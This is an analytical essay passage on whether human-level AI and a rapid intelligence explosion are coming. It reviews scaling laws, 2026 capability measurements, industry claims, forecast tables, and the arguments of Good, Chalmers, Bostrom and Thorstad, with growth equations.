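Critics of step 2 have long argued that faster computers will not produce human-level intelligence without the right software. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves made this case against Kurzweil in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011). They thought that human-level software would require a deep scientific understanding of human thought, and that such understanding does not grow exponentially, because the more scientists learn about a natural system, the more special cases and further questions they find. Allen and Greaves called this the complexity brake.

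Kurzweil answered that the genome limits how complicated the brain's basic design can be. The brain repeats the same patterns of circuitry, so scientists need to understand those patterns, not every connection. This is a fair point about size, but a short design can still be very hard to work out. Researchers have known the wiring of a worm with 302 neurons since 1986, and its genome is much shorter than a person's, but they still can't fully explain its behaviour.

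The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus doubted that progress on easy problems counts as progress towards intelligence. His paper *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012) criticises the assumption that AI research is moving along a continuum that ends in human intelligence, so that any improvement brings it closer. His brother Stuart compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. A monkey could keep climbing taller trees for a long time before it became obvious that climbing was the wrong method.

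Moravec himself gave another reason for caution, now known as Moravec's paradox. Computers easily learned to do things people find hard, such as playing draughts well, but struggled to match the perception and movement of a one-year-old. In an exchange with the economist Robin Hanson, Moravec said that the founders of AI had made "a giant mistake" by imitating only the conscious surface of thought. He believed that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs enormous computing power and stored knowledge (Hanson and Moravec, 1998).

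His numbers explain the paradox rather well. A person doing sums by hand performs less than one instruction per second, while the retina alone performs the equivalent of a billion. Seeing still feels easier than arithmetic because a large part of the brain does it without our noticing, whereas the brain is badly suited to sums.

Unlike Allen and Dreyfus, Moravec thought more computing power would solve the problem. Hanson asked him whose computer set the pace of progress. If it was the typical researcher's, Hanson suggested, the field could speed up by firing most researchers and giving supercomputers to the rest. The AI companies have since given a few research teams enormous computers, but they have also hired more researchers.

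### Learning and scaling laws

The main reply to Allen is that programmers do not need to understand a skill if a machine can learn it from examples. Moravec described an early case, programs that read printed text. In the late 1980s, when these programs ran on computers that performed about 10 million instructions per second, they relied on letter features that programmers had designed by hand. When computers became ten times as fast, programs appeared that could learn unusual typefaces from examples, and the best later programs learned everything from examples.

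The same thing happened on a larger scale with neural networks. Dettmers (2015) notes that solid ideas from the 1990s did not work on the slow computers of the time, and that progress became rapid once researchers ran them on graphics processors. This supports Moravec's claim that hardware determines the pace of progress, although the ideas had to exist already. Dettmers did not accept all of step 2, because he questioned whether Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing power was anywhere near high enough.

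Jared Kaplan and colleagues turned the relation between compute and performance into a formula in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They measured a model's loss, which is a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, and trained models of many sizes. With the best choice of model size, the loss fell as a power of the compute C:

L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.05

Here C₀ is a constant fitted to the data. Ten times as much compute reduces the loss by 11%, since 10^−0.05 is about 0.89. Halving the loss requires 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute. The returns diminish steeply but predictably, so companies could decide to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run with a good idea of the loss it would reach.

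In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found that developers had been making models too large and training them on too little text, and that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion. Their model Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, outperformed one with 280 billion that had used about the same compute, so a better method achieved a gain that would otherwise have taken more hardware.

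The scaling laws have changed step 2. Moravec and Kurzweil used the brain's computing power as their target but had no method for turning compute into intelligence. Companies now have a method, and they can use the scaling laws to predict how well a model will guess the next word. But the laws don't show how good those guesses must be before the model can do a lawyer's job.

Some sceptics take the smoothness of the curve as evidence that nothing dramatic is coming. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, plots AI's progress from 2012 to 2025 as a straight line with no acceleration. He calculated the line from the growth of training compute using Kaplan's power law, not from measured results, and this method always produces a straight line on his graph when compute grows exponentially. He also reports that yearly gains on MMLU, a broad exam of school and professional knowledge, fell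 from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, but by then the best models were answering about 90% of the questions correctly and had few points left to gain.

El Louadi's better point is that people supplied every major new idea in AI between 2023 and 2025. Allen was wrong that researchers would have to understand human thought first. But they did need new methods as well as bigger computers, and hardware trends can't be used to predict when someone will think of such methods.

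### What AI systems could do by late 2026

The research organisation METR measures how long a task AI systems can handle. It has skilled people do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The task length at which the curve falls to 50% is the model's time horizon. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the time horizon rose from a few minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, to about three and a half hours for GPT-5 in 2025, though METR later lowered some recent values by up to 20%.

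In spring 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours". It considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because its test set contains too few tasks that long, so the current set can't track further progress well. The measure also requires only a 50% success rate, which is less than most employers expect, and the tasks are more clearly defined than most jobs.

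The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests to avoid the limits of any single one. Its statistical model estimates both the difficulty of each test and the ability of each AI system, so new, hard tests can measure progress after models have mastered old ones. The index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's figures for September 2026 put GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model, at 167.

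Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve, including a hyperbola, to earlier data from this index, METR's time horizons and two other measures, then checked how well each curve predicted later results. Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. The best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for older models and another, two to three times as steep, for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Since Epoch used the logarithm of METR's horizons, a straight line there means exponential growth. Several accelerating curves did about as well, so the data are compatible with a hyperbola but do not favour one.

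The three measures mostly cover mathematics and programming. A computer can check answers in both fields automatically, which makes it easy to train a model by rewarding correct ones. The fourth measure, WeirdML, gives models unusual machine-learning problems with only five attempts and no outside tools, and it showed no acceleration. Epoch warns that only about a year of WeirdML data predates the reasoning models, so a change would be hard to detect.

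ARC-AGI-3, a test by the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of small interactive games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of the games, while the best AI system scored 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026. AI models play through a harness, software that connects them to the game and manages what they remember of earlier moves. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which is the same for every company's model, and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory.

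The lower score is the right one for comparing models, but the higher one is arguably a better guide to what the technology can do, since people also use their own memories when they play. The test was meant to show what AI could not do, but by either score it stopped doing that after about six months. The ARC Prize Foundation does not conclude from this that Astra has human-level intelligence.

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that its AI model Claude had improved a result related to the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, but could not resolve the hypothesis itself. On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, announced that he and Claude had proved it.

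According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge started from a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. One of its techniques does not work for whole numbers, so he devised a chain of transformations to replace it, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Alpöge credited Claude with the crucial steps and said he was not yet an expert in those parts of the argument.

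He published the proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran four separate machine checks, all without errors. Such checks can confirm that a proof is valid, but people still have to make sure that the theorem it proves is the Riemann hypothesis. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library did so and certified both the statement and the proof. A readable version did not yet exist. Rubinstein's draft of 22 November was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen unproved assumptions taken from the Lean code.

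At least in mathematics, this makes it hard to defend Dreyfus's view that AI's methods bring early progress but cannot reach human-level ability. It also fits Epoch's explanation that progress is fastest where answers are easy to check automatically, as proofs in Lean are.

### The claims that the singularity has arrived

Three of the best-known people in the industry have said the singularity is here or close, but each means something different by it. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, ended Google's developer conference in May 2026 by saying "we're at the foothills of the singularity". In Semafor's *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*, he said he uses the word for the present era, in which AI agents are starting to work and parts of science are speeding up. He does not expect superintelligence to arrive on a particular day. La Gaceta's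 *Cómo piensa Demis Hassabis, el Premio Nobel de Google* reports his proposed test for human-level AI, which is whether a model given only what people knew in 1901 can come up with what Einstein published in 1905.

When Altman said in July that the world is in the singularity, he was referring to a steady exponential. He had already written in a 2025 essay, *The Gentle Singularity*, that humanity was past the event horizon. According to The Indian Express' *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism*, he also predicted in the essay that AI would produce new scientific insights by 2026 and that robots doing physical tasks would be common by 2027. The first prediction has come true, at least in mathematics, but the second looks doubtful.

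Elon Musk made the strongest claim. In response to the Riemann proof, he wrote on X on 22 November, "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity" (quoted in El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI*, 2026). He did not say which model he meant.

The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied the same day that this was "a rather strange kind of superintelligence". NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reproduces his post. He wrote that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours, yet no car can drive itself everywhere and in all conditions, despite billions of hours of training data. He added that no robot can come close to what an eight-year-old does without prior training. Other users objected that a 17-year-old has had 17 years of training, and that driverless taxis already carry passengers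 and drive better than people.

The first objection has some merit, but those 17 years include far less driving than the cars' training data. Driverless taxis are a real achievement, though they operate only in selected areas. LeCun is describing Moravec's paradox as it stands in 2026. He is right to disagree with Musk, because a superintelligence has to exceed people in virtually every domain, and a machine that can prove theorems but can't tidy a child's bedroom doesn't meet that standard.

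The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained that none of the executives had defined what they meant. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* quotes his argument that technology has not accelerated beyond human control, because people can still shut AI systems off but choose not to, mainly out of greed. He doubts the singularity will happen this decade. Marcus wrote before the Riemann proof, but the proof does not affect whether people can shut AI systems off.

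Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, professors at the University of Sydney, argue that human and machine intelligence cannot be ranked on a single scale. AI already far exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do, and people imagine a mind behind the text because the systems talk as we do. If they are right, it makes little sense to ask when AI will "catch up".

That would be a serious problem for Moravec, whose flood rises evenly over the whole landscape. It is less of a problem for step 2 itself, because one can go through people's intellectual tasks one by one without assuming they form a ladder. But it means there may never be an AI at roughly human level, because by the time a machine can do the last remaining task, it will probably have been superhuman at most of the others for years.

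Bostrom, also quoted in *The Week*, said one remaining gap is that current systems cannot keep learning from experience, so using them is like working with a brilliant recruit who is always on the first day of the job. The two ARC-AGI-3 scores are evidence of the same weakness, since better handling of the model's memory alone raised the result from 62.7% to 99.9%.

### Forecasts and Kurzweil's 2029

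Kurzweil's prediction that AI will match people by 2029 looked extreme in 1999 and is now near the early end of a wide range of forecasts. The table gives forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and "superforecasters" (people with a strong forecasting record), and from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions. Altman's date comes from Mint's *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI is now at 'singularity' stage*.

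| Forecaster | What is supposed to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Kurzweil | AI can do everything any person can | 2029 |
| Altman | AI surpasses people in most fields | 2030 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | AI beats top professionals in all mainly non-physical jobs | 2047 |
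| Experts, spring 2026 | The same | 2050 |

Much of the disagreement comes from the definitions. Metaculus's weaker version requires a single system to pass a few tests, including a maths exam and an old video game. The stronger version adds a long conversation in which judges try to expose the machine. It also requires the system to assemble a model car, which takes some of the physical skill that LeCun finds missing. The experts' median date of 2050 is conditional on such an AI arriving before 2100, which they considered 80% likely. The Forecasting Research Institute says that recent results suggest its typical expert is underestimating progress.

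AI Futures, a group that forecasts from trends in AI's abilities, estimated in April 2026 that METR's time horizon doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. At that rate, it would grow from 16 hours in March 2026 to 2,000 hours, a full year of work, after seven doublings, in the second half of 2028. This extrapolation goes far beyond anything METR can measure and covers mostly software. But if the trend holds and extends to other work, Kurzweil's date no longer requires progress faster than the present trend.

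However, Kurzweil's reasoning has held up much worse than his date. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs how he dated the singularity to 2045. He expected $1,000 to buy 10^17 calculations per second in the early 2030s, and his book extends the curve to 10^26 by the mid-2040s. If computing power per dollar doubles every two and a half years from what Colossus provided in 2025, $1,000 will buy only 8 × 10^15 calculations per second by 2045, less than a ten-billionth of the figure on Kurzweil's curve. If AI matches people around 2029, it will be because companies spent billions of dollars on single machines and found better training methods, neither of which his curve predicted.

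Many people suspect that forecasters choose dates they would live to see. In 1993 Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, listed colleagues who had predicted that people would copy their minds into computers. The predicted dates all fell around the colleagues' own seventieth birthdays. The writer Kevin Kelly later named this pattern the Maes-Garreau law, after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau.

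Some well-known forecasts of human-level or greater intelligence seem to fit.

| Forecaster | Born | Latest date given | Age at that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon (1965) | 1916 | 1985 | 69 |
| Good (1966) | 1916 | 2000 | 84 |
| Vinge (1993) | 1944 | 2030 | 86 |
| Kurzweil (1999) | 1948 | 2029 | 81 |
| Altman | 1985 | 2030 | 45 |

But these famous forecasters are not a fair sample, and anyone who expects AI within a few decades will tend to pick a date within their own lifetime. The law is only interesting if older forecasters pick earlier dates than younger ones at the same time. Kurzweil and Altman were born 37 years apart, but their predicted dates differ by one year.

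Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested the idea in *How We're Predicting AI — or Failing to* (2012). They compared the dates in 95 predictions of human-level AI with each forecaster's life expectancy. They found no sign of the pattern Maes had noticed, as the dates fell both well before and well after the forecasters' expected deaths. However, more than a third of forecasters placed human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when they made the prediction. The experts' and superforecasters' dates of 2050 and 2047 are close to that range, while Metaculus and Altman now predict human-level AI within two to six years.

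## The argument that human-level AI leads to superintelligence

Step 3 holds that if one of these forecasts comes true and an AI system can do essentially all the intellectual work that people can do, superintelligence will follow, probably soon. The argument depends on what happens once machines are better than people at designing machines, and not much on how the human-level system works.

### Good's argument

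Set out as premises and a conclusion, the reasoning in Good's 1966 paper comes to this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person.
2. Designing machines is one of these activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Therefore an intelligence explosion would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

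The first line is a definition and the second is hard to dispute. The step from line 3 to line 4 is harder to justify, because a machine that designs better than people do might still be unable to design anything better than itself. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) supplies the missing argument in *The Singularity*. If people designed the machine, it cannot be better than the best machine people can design. But it is a better designer than people, so it can design a machine better than any that people can design, and therefore better than itself. The same reasoning applies to each successor.

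This gives an endless series of improvements, but each might be smaller than the last. For example, the series 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on rises forever but never reaches 2. Most of the later dispute is about how large the improvements would be.

Chalmers also distinguishes the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", which the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff described in 1985. Suppose AI systems design computer chips, and two years of their work doubles the speed of the chips they run on. Each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, so speed grows hyperbolically. The laws of physics would eventually end this process. Either explosion could happen without the other, since a mind can become faster without having better ideas.

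### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average person, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises:

- Equivalence: there will be AI before long.
- Extension: if there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
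- Amplification: if there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Each premise holds only "absent defeaters", meaning if nothing, such as a war or a ban, stops people or machines from using their ability to build intelligent systems. Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. In 2010 he thought human-level AI would probably arrive before 2100, but he would be surprised if it arrived within thirty years.

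Chalmers gives two arguments for equivalence. The first is that the brain is a machine, so people will eventually be able to emulate it. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do so much faster. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), he answered 26 commentaries on his paper and gave the second argument less weight. Two commentators, Carl Shulman and Bostrom, had pointed out that intelligence may have evolved through extraordinary luck. We could not tell from our own existence, because observers exist only on planets where intelligence evolved.

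The extension premise depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Having children creates human-level intelligence, but parents can't have more intelligent children by getting better at conceiving. Brain emulation has a similar problem, because copying a brain more accurately doesn't make the copy more intelligent than the original. Machine learning is extendible, since developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer.

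The extension premise now looks like the safest of the three. Companies are approaching human-level AI through machine learning, a method they have already extended many times. Since AI exceeds people at many tasks today, the first system to match people at the rest would be close to AI+ from the start.

The amplification premise is Good's argument in a more exact form. Call the first AI+ system AI₁ and its creator AI₀, and let δ be the ratio of AI₁'s intelligence to AI₀'s. If each system can create one at least δ times as intelligent as itself, the series eventually passes any level. For example, if δ is 1.1, each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last. If superintelligence means a hundred times human intelligence, the series reaches it in 49 generations, because 1.1^49 is about 107.

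### The proportionality thesis

The amplification premise makes one claim that is not a definition or arithmetic, or nearly so: each system can improve on itself by as much as its creator did. Chalmers bases this on the proportionality thesis, that as systems become more intelligent, they become proportionally better at designing intelligent systems. He considers denying this thesis perhaps the most promising way to resist his argument and describes three ways it could fail.

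- Intelligence might have an upper limit not far above the human level.
- Returns might diminish. A 10% increase in intelligence might allow only a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. The machines would then never become more than about 21% more intelligent than the system they started from, however many generations they built.
- Intelligence might have little to do with the ability to design. A cleverer system need not be a better engineer.

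The thesis only has to hold for one type of system that people can build, not for every possible mind, and for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence.

Chalmers thinks an upper limit just above human intelligence is unlikely, because it would be surprising if evolution had recently come close to the best possible mind. He takes diminishing returns more seriously, but responds that Alan Turing was only somewhat better at design than an average person, yet designed a computer, while the average person designed nothing important. He thinks small gains in ability lead, if anything, to larger gains in what people build.

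In his 2012 reply, Chalmers called the proportionality thesis the key issue and regretted that none of his commentators had concentrated on it. The computer scientist Drew McDermott had come closest by objecting that a series of ever smaller gains reaches a limit. Chalmers replied that his argument defines each gain as at least δ, so the gains can't keep shrinking. This answers only the formal objection, because McDermott can still deny that machines will keep making gains of that size.

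Chalmers has a better reply, which is that even if intelligence itself hardly improved, greater speed and numbers could have much of the same effect. He imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of brilliant scientists achieved in five years on the Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb programme. He puts such a being at least as far above people as people are above dogs.

A teacher in one of his audiences suggested a parody that shows how much the argument depends on the thesis. A superteacher is someone we teach to surpass every existing teacher. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Hardly anyone would believe this. As Chalmers says, a teacher who is 10% better need not produce pupils who are 10% better teachers, and the human brain can only learn so much. Defenders of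 Good's argument have to explain why designing AI is different. The most obvious difference is that an AI designer can change the mind it is working on, while a teacher has to work with the brains pupils already have.

### Bostrom's equation

Chalmers asks how much each generation improves on the last. Bostrom's 2014 book asks how fast a system improves, and it answers with an equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

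Optimisation power is the design effort that people and machines put into improving the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is the effort needed for one unit of improvement. According to *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's summary of the chapter, Bostrom calls the rise from human level to superintelligence a fast takeoff if it takes minutes to days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or centuries. He considers a fast or moderate takeoff more likely than a slow one.

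He expects optimisation power to rise because a system that becomes capable of AI research adds its own effort to that of its designers. Thorstad lists the reasons he gives for expecting low recalcitrance. If the first human-level AI is an emulated brain, programmers could quickly simplify it or emulate other people's brains. An AI could absorb the Library of Congress. Its owners could run it on more or faster hardware. A single insight might be all that is missing. And a system might reach the point where general reasoning, rather than specialised skill, drives most of its progress, and then apply that reasoning to itself.

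In Bostrom's best-known example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. The following equation reproduces these figures, with intelligence I starting at 1:

dI/dt = k × I × (1 + I), where k = ln 2 / 18 per month

The 1 in the brackets is the constant effort of the human designers. The I next to it is the machine's own effort, which equals theirs at the start and grows with its intelligence. The I outside the brackets comes from recalcitrance, which is 1/I in this example, so a system twice as intelligent needs half as much effort for the next unit of improvement. Reaching level I takes 18 × ln(2I / (1 + I)) / ln 2 months. As I grows, 2I / (1 + I) approaches 2, so the time approaches 18 months.

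The table shows what happens if only recalcitrance behaves differently. All three columns start at the same rate of improvement.

| Intelligence | Recalcitrance falls (1/I) | Recalcitrance constant | Recalcitrance rises (I) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 7.5 months | 10.5 months | 15.4 months |
| 10 times | 15.5 months | 3.7 years | 15.8 years |
| 1,000 times | just under 18 months | 13.5 years | about 2,100 years |
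| Infinite | 18 months | never | never |

The first doubling takes roughly a year in every column, so it would be hard to tell from that doubling alone which column matched the real world. A thousandfold increase takes from a year and a half to two thousand years, depending on the assumption about recalcitrance.

### Thorstad's five reasons

Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* is the most sustained attack on these growth assumptions. He grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that AI may come close to the human level, but he denies that self-improving systems will then quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

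He begins by arguing that a long period of exponential or hyperbolic growth is an extraordinary claim and so requires extraordinary evidence. To show how much growth is at stake, he calculates that intelligence would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold if it grew by 2% a year, and 20 years if it doubled every two years. This is reasonable, but it establishes only that those who predict such growth have the burden of proof.

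Good ideas also become harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back. The easy fish are caught first, and the ones that remain are deeper and warier. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by more than 60%, while growth in crop yields per acre fell by 15%. Thorstad argues that using AI systems as researchers would not help, because the difficulty lies in the remaining ideas rather than in the researchers. AI systems would not change how difficult those ideas are, but the rate of discovery also depends on how many researchers there are and how good they are.

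Bottlenecks could slow the whole process. If nine-tenths of a computation becomes infinitely fast and the rest stays the same, the whole runs only ten times as fast. AI research also has slow parts, such as building chip factories and power stations. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* describes two others: a fixed amount of computing power limits how many experiments AI researchers can run at once, and training each new generation of AI can take months. A tenfold limit on the speedup would rule out a takeoff in days but still allow a decade of research in a year.

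Thorstad's fourth reason is physical limits. The smallest parts of the best transistors are about ten atoms wide, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars. These limits will certainly slow the growth of hardware. But they do not show that intelligence has to stop near the human level, since a brain runs on 20 watts and the electricity Colossus draws could power 15 million brains.

Thorstad's last reason is that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites work by Neil Thompson and colleagues on chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil reservoir modelling. In all five, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. If intelligence works the same way,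 exponential growth in intelligence would require computing power to grow faster than exponentially.

This is his most important reason, but it depends on how performance is measured. In chess, performance means the Elo rating, which is logarithmic. Every additional 400 points of advantage multiplies a player's odds by ten, so when the rating rises linearly, the odds rise exponentially. Chalmers noted in 2010 that if his own argument works for one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail for a rescaled version of that measure, such as its logarithm. He therefore asks for a measure that fits people's intuitive sense of intelligence.

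Recent AI systems show the same ambiguity. Their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen roughly linearly, while their time horizon, as measured by METR, grew exponentially over about the same period. Thorstad asks defenders of the singularity to name a plausible measure that consistently grows exponentially, and he says nobody has done so. The time horizon now seems to qualify, but he also asks them to explain why growth on their measure should make AI proportionately better at designing AI. METR's results do not show that a system with twice the time horizon is twice as good at AI research.

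### Thorstad's replies to Chalmers and Bostrom

Thorstad's criticism of Chalmers focuses on the example of Turing, a single observation from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Sceptics deny that the proportionality thesis will keep holding through many generations of self-improvement, not that it ever held.

Thorstad also thinks the example confuses intelligence with the ability to design. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, but they could not have designed a computer. If Chalmers spoke only of design ability instead, it would no longer be clear that Turing was only slightly better than an average person, or that the computers he designed could design anything at all. Thorstad is right about this, and it leaves the thesis with very little direct support in Chalmers's paper.

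He accepts that improving emulated brains, reading the Library of Congress and adding hardware are plausible ways to make an AI better, but says nothing shows that the gains would be large enough or last long enough to produce an explosion. He thinks two of Bostrom's other reasons, the clever insight and the shift to general reasoning, merely restate the hope that an explosion will happen. A commenter in the reading group *Superintelligence 6* similarly argued that extra hardware and extra reading are one-off gains, and that AI developers had probably used up both already. That was premature, because companies have since improved AI enormously by training models on trillions of words and spending billions of dollars on chips. But an AI can still gain only once from reading the existing text.

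Bostrom appeals to history to support his assumption that recalcitrance falls as 1/I. He supposes that a system's capacity doubles every 18 months, roughly as Moore's law and better software would suggest, while the effort behind it stays about constant. Thorstad answers that hardware is not intelligence and that the effort was far from constant, since the number of researchers needed to double chip density grew about 18-fold. He concludes that recalcitrance has been rising.

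This conclusion is wrong for hardware. Bostrom defines recalcitrance as the effort per unit of improvement, whereas the factor of 18 is the increase in effort per doubling. Chip density doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014. The last doubling took 18 times as much effort as the first but added about a million times as many transistors, so the effort per added transistor fell by a factor of more than 50,000. Recalcitrance fell, though by less than the factor of a million that Bostrom's formula implies. Thorstad's reply to Bostrom therefore depends on his other point, that intelligence lags far behind hardware.

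### Why diminishing returns are not enough

The chip industry's figures also show that diminishing returns do not by themselves rule out accelerating growth. Each doubling of density took about 14% more research than the one before. Human researchers do not become twice as productive when chips become twice as dense, so the companies had to hire more of them. Suppose the chips did the research and each doubling made them twice as productive. Each doubling would then take about 57% as long as the last (1.14 / 2), even though it still required 14% more research.

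Forethought applies this argument to AI software. It estimates that the research effort needed to improve software is probably growing more slowly than the software is improving. In its model, the feedback loop therefore overcomes diminishing returns, and the first systems that fully automate AI development could create dramatically better ones within months, even with fixed computing power.

Thorstad knows that models of explosive growth often include diminishing returns, but he argues that even a small decline in productivity becomes large when it compounds over many cycles. The gain in research ability also compounds over those cycles, so the outcome depends on which effect is larger.

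### Whether intelligence is one quantity

The argument assumes that intelligence is a single quantity that can grow tenfold or a thousandfold. Thorstad lists the philosopher Jesse Prinz (*Singularity and Inevitable Doom*) among the critics who doubt this. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) develop the objection in detail in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They consider a system generally intelligent to the extent that it can use information to reach many different goals in many different environments. To turn that into one number, a researcher would have to list all the goals and environments and decide how much each should count. Any such choice is arbitrary, and another equally plausible one would give a very different result.

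Human vision requires very complex processing, but nobody knows how much it should count relative to solving word puzzles in a measure of intelligence. IQ tests don't help, because a high score predicts other abilities only in people, and perhaps not even in them. Language models already score above the human average on such tests but still make mistakes that few people would make. Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that intelligence cannot be what is growing exponentially, because it has no single scale.

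The AI researcher François Chollet has proposed a definition of intelligence that avoids some of these problems. Thorstad summarizes it as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it knew beforehand, how much experience it had and how different the new tasks are from the old. By this standard, a language model that needs far more text than a person to learn the same thing is less intelligent than that person, even if it knows more. But Chollet's definition still applies only to a range of tasks that someone has to choose.

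Chalmers anticipated the objection and tried to state his argument without the word "intelligence". He replaced it with two abilities, G and H. G is self-amplifying, meaning that any increase in G brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems that have G. H is an ability people care about, and large enough increases in G always produce some increase in H. For example, G might be programming ability and H some kind of reasoning.

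Suppose that people can create a system whose G is δ times their own, with δ greater than 1. Because G is self-amplifying, that system can create one whose G is at least δ times its own, and so on. G therefore grows without limit, and H grows with it.

This version answers Chilson and Schwitzgebel because it only requires comparing systems on a particular ability, and few people would deny that one program can write better code than another. But it still assumes the proportionality thesis, now as part of the definition of G. It also needs a new premise, that the abilities people care about rise together with G. Chalmers finds this more plausible for scientific ability than for wisdom or happiness. He adds that a brilliant designer need not have an ability itself, as long as it can build other systems that do.

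The new premise is important because AI has recently progressed fastest in mathematics and programming, and AI research consists largely of programming. An explosion in AI's ability to do AI research is therefore easier to imagine than one that also covers politics or plumbing.

### What each side has to defend

Those who accept step 3 have to defend the proportionality thesis, or something close to it, for the ability to do AI research and for several dozen generations. They also have to show that other abilities would follow. Bostrom's timetable further requires that recalcitrance keep falling for intelligence itself, not just for transistors, and that no bottleneck hold up the work for more than a few months.

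Sceptics have to show that diminishing returns would stop the process before machines are far beyond people. Thorstad makes a good case that intelligence will not grow a thousandfold in 18 months. But he also says that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge, and nobody knows how far beyond it research would have to go to produce superintelligence.

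## The growth equations of self-improving AI

Defenders and critics of step 3 mostly disagree about how much each improvement in AI helps with the next one. One equation can express most of their positions. Let A be some measure of how capable AI is, and dA/dt the rate at which A grows. Then

dA/dt = k × A^p

The constant k sets the overall speed, and the exponent p sets how strongly an AI's capability affects its rate of improvement. If p is 0, better AI does not speed up research. If p is 1, AI that is twice as capable improves twice as fast, and if p is 2, it improves four times as fast.

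### What the exponent does

In this table A starts at 1 and k is 0.1 per year, so every row begins with the same rate of improvement.

| p | First doubling | Thousandfold growth | Infinity | Each doubling takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 years | 9,990 years | never | 2 times as long as the last |
| 0.5 | 8.3 years | 612 years | never | 1.4 times as long |
| 1 | 6.9 years | 69 years | never | the same time |
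| 1.5 | 5.9 years | 19.4 years | 20 years | 0.7 times as long |
| 2 | 5 years | 9.99 years | 10 years | half as long |

If p is below 1, growth continues forever, but each doubling takes longer than the one before. Growth is exponential if p is exactly 1 and hyperbolic if p is above 1. In Bostrom's example of a takeoff in 18 months, p approaches 2 once the machine does nearly all the work.

A short calculation gives the date of infinity. At level A, the system needs a time of dA / (k × A^p) to gain a further small amount dA. Adding up these times from the starting level A₀ to a later level A gives

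t = (A₀^(1−p) − A^(1−p)) / (k × (p − 1))

If p is greater than 1, the exponent 1 − p is negative, so A^(1−p) shrinks to nothing as A grows. The time it takes A to pass every finite level is therefore

T = A₀^(1−p) / (k × (p − 1))

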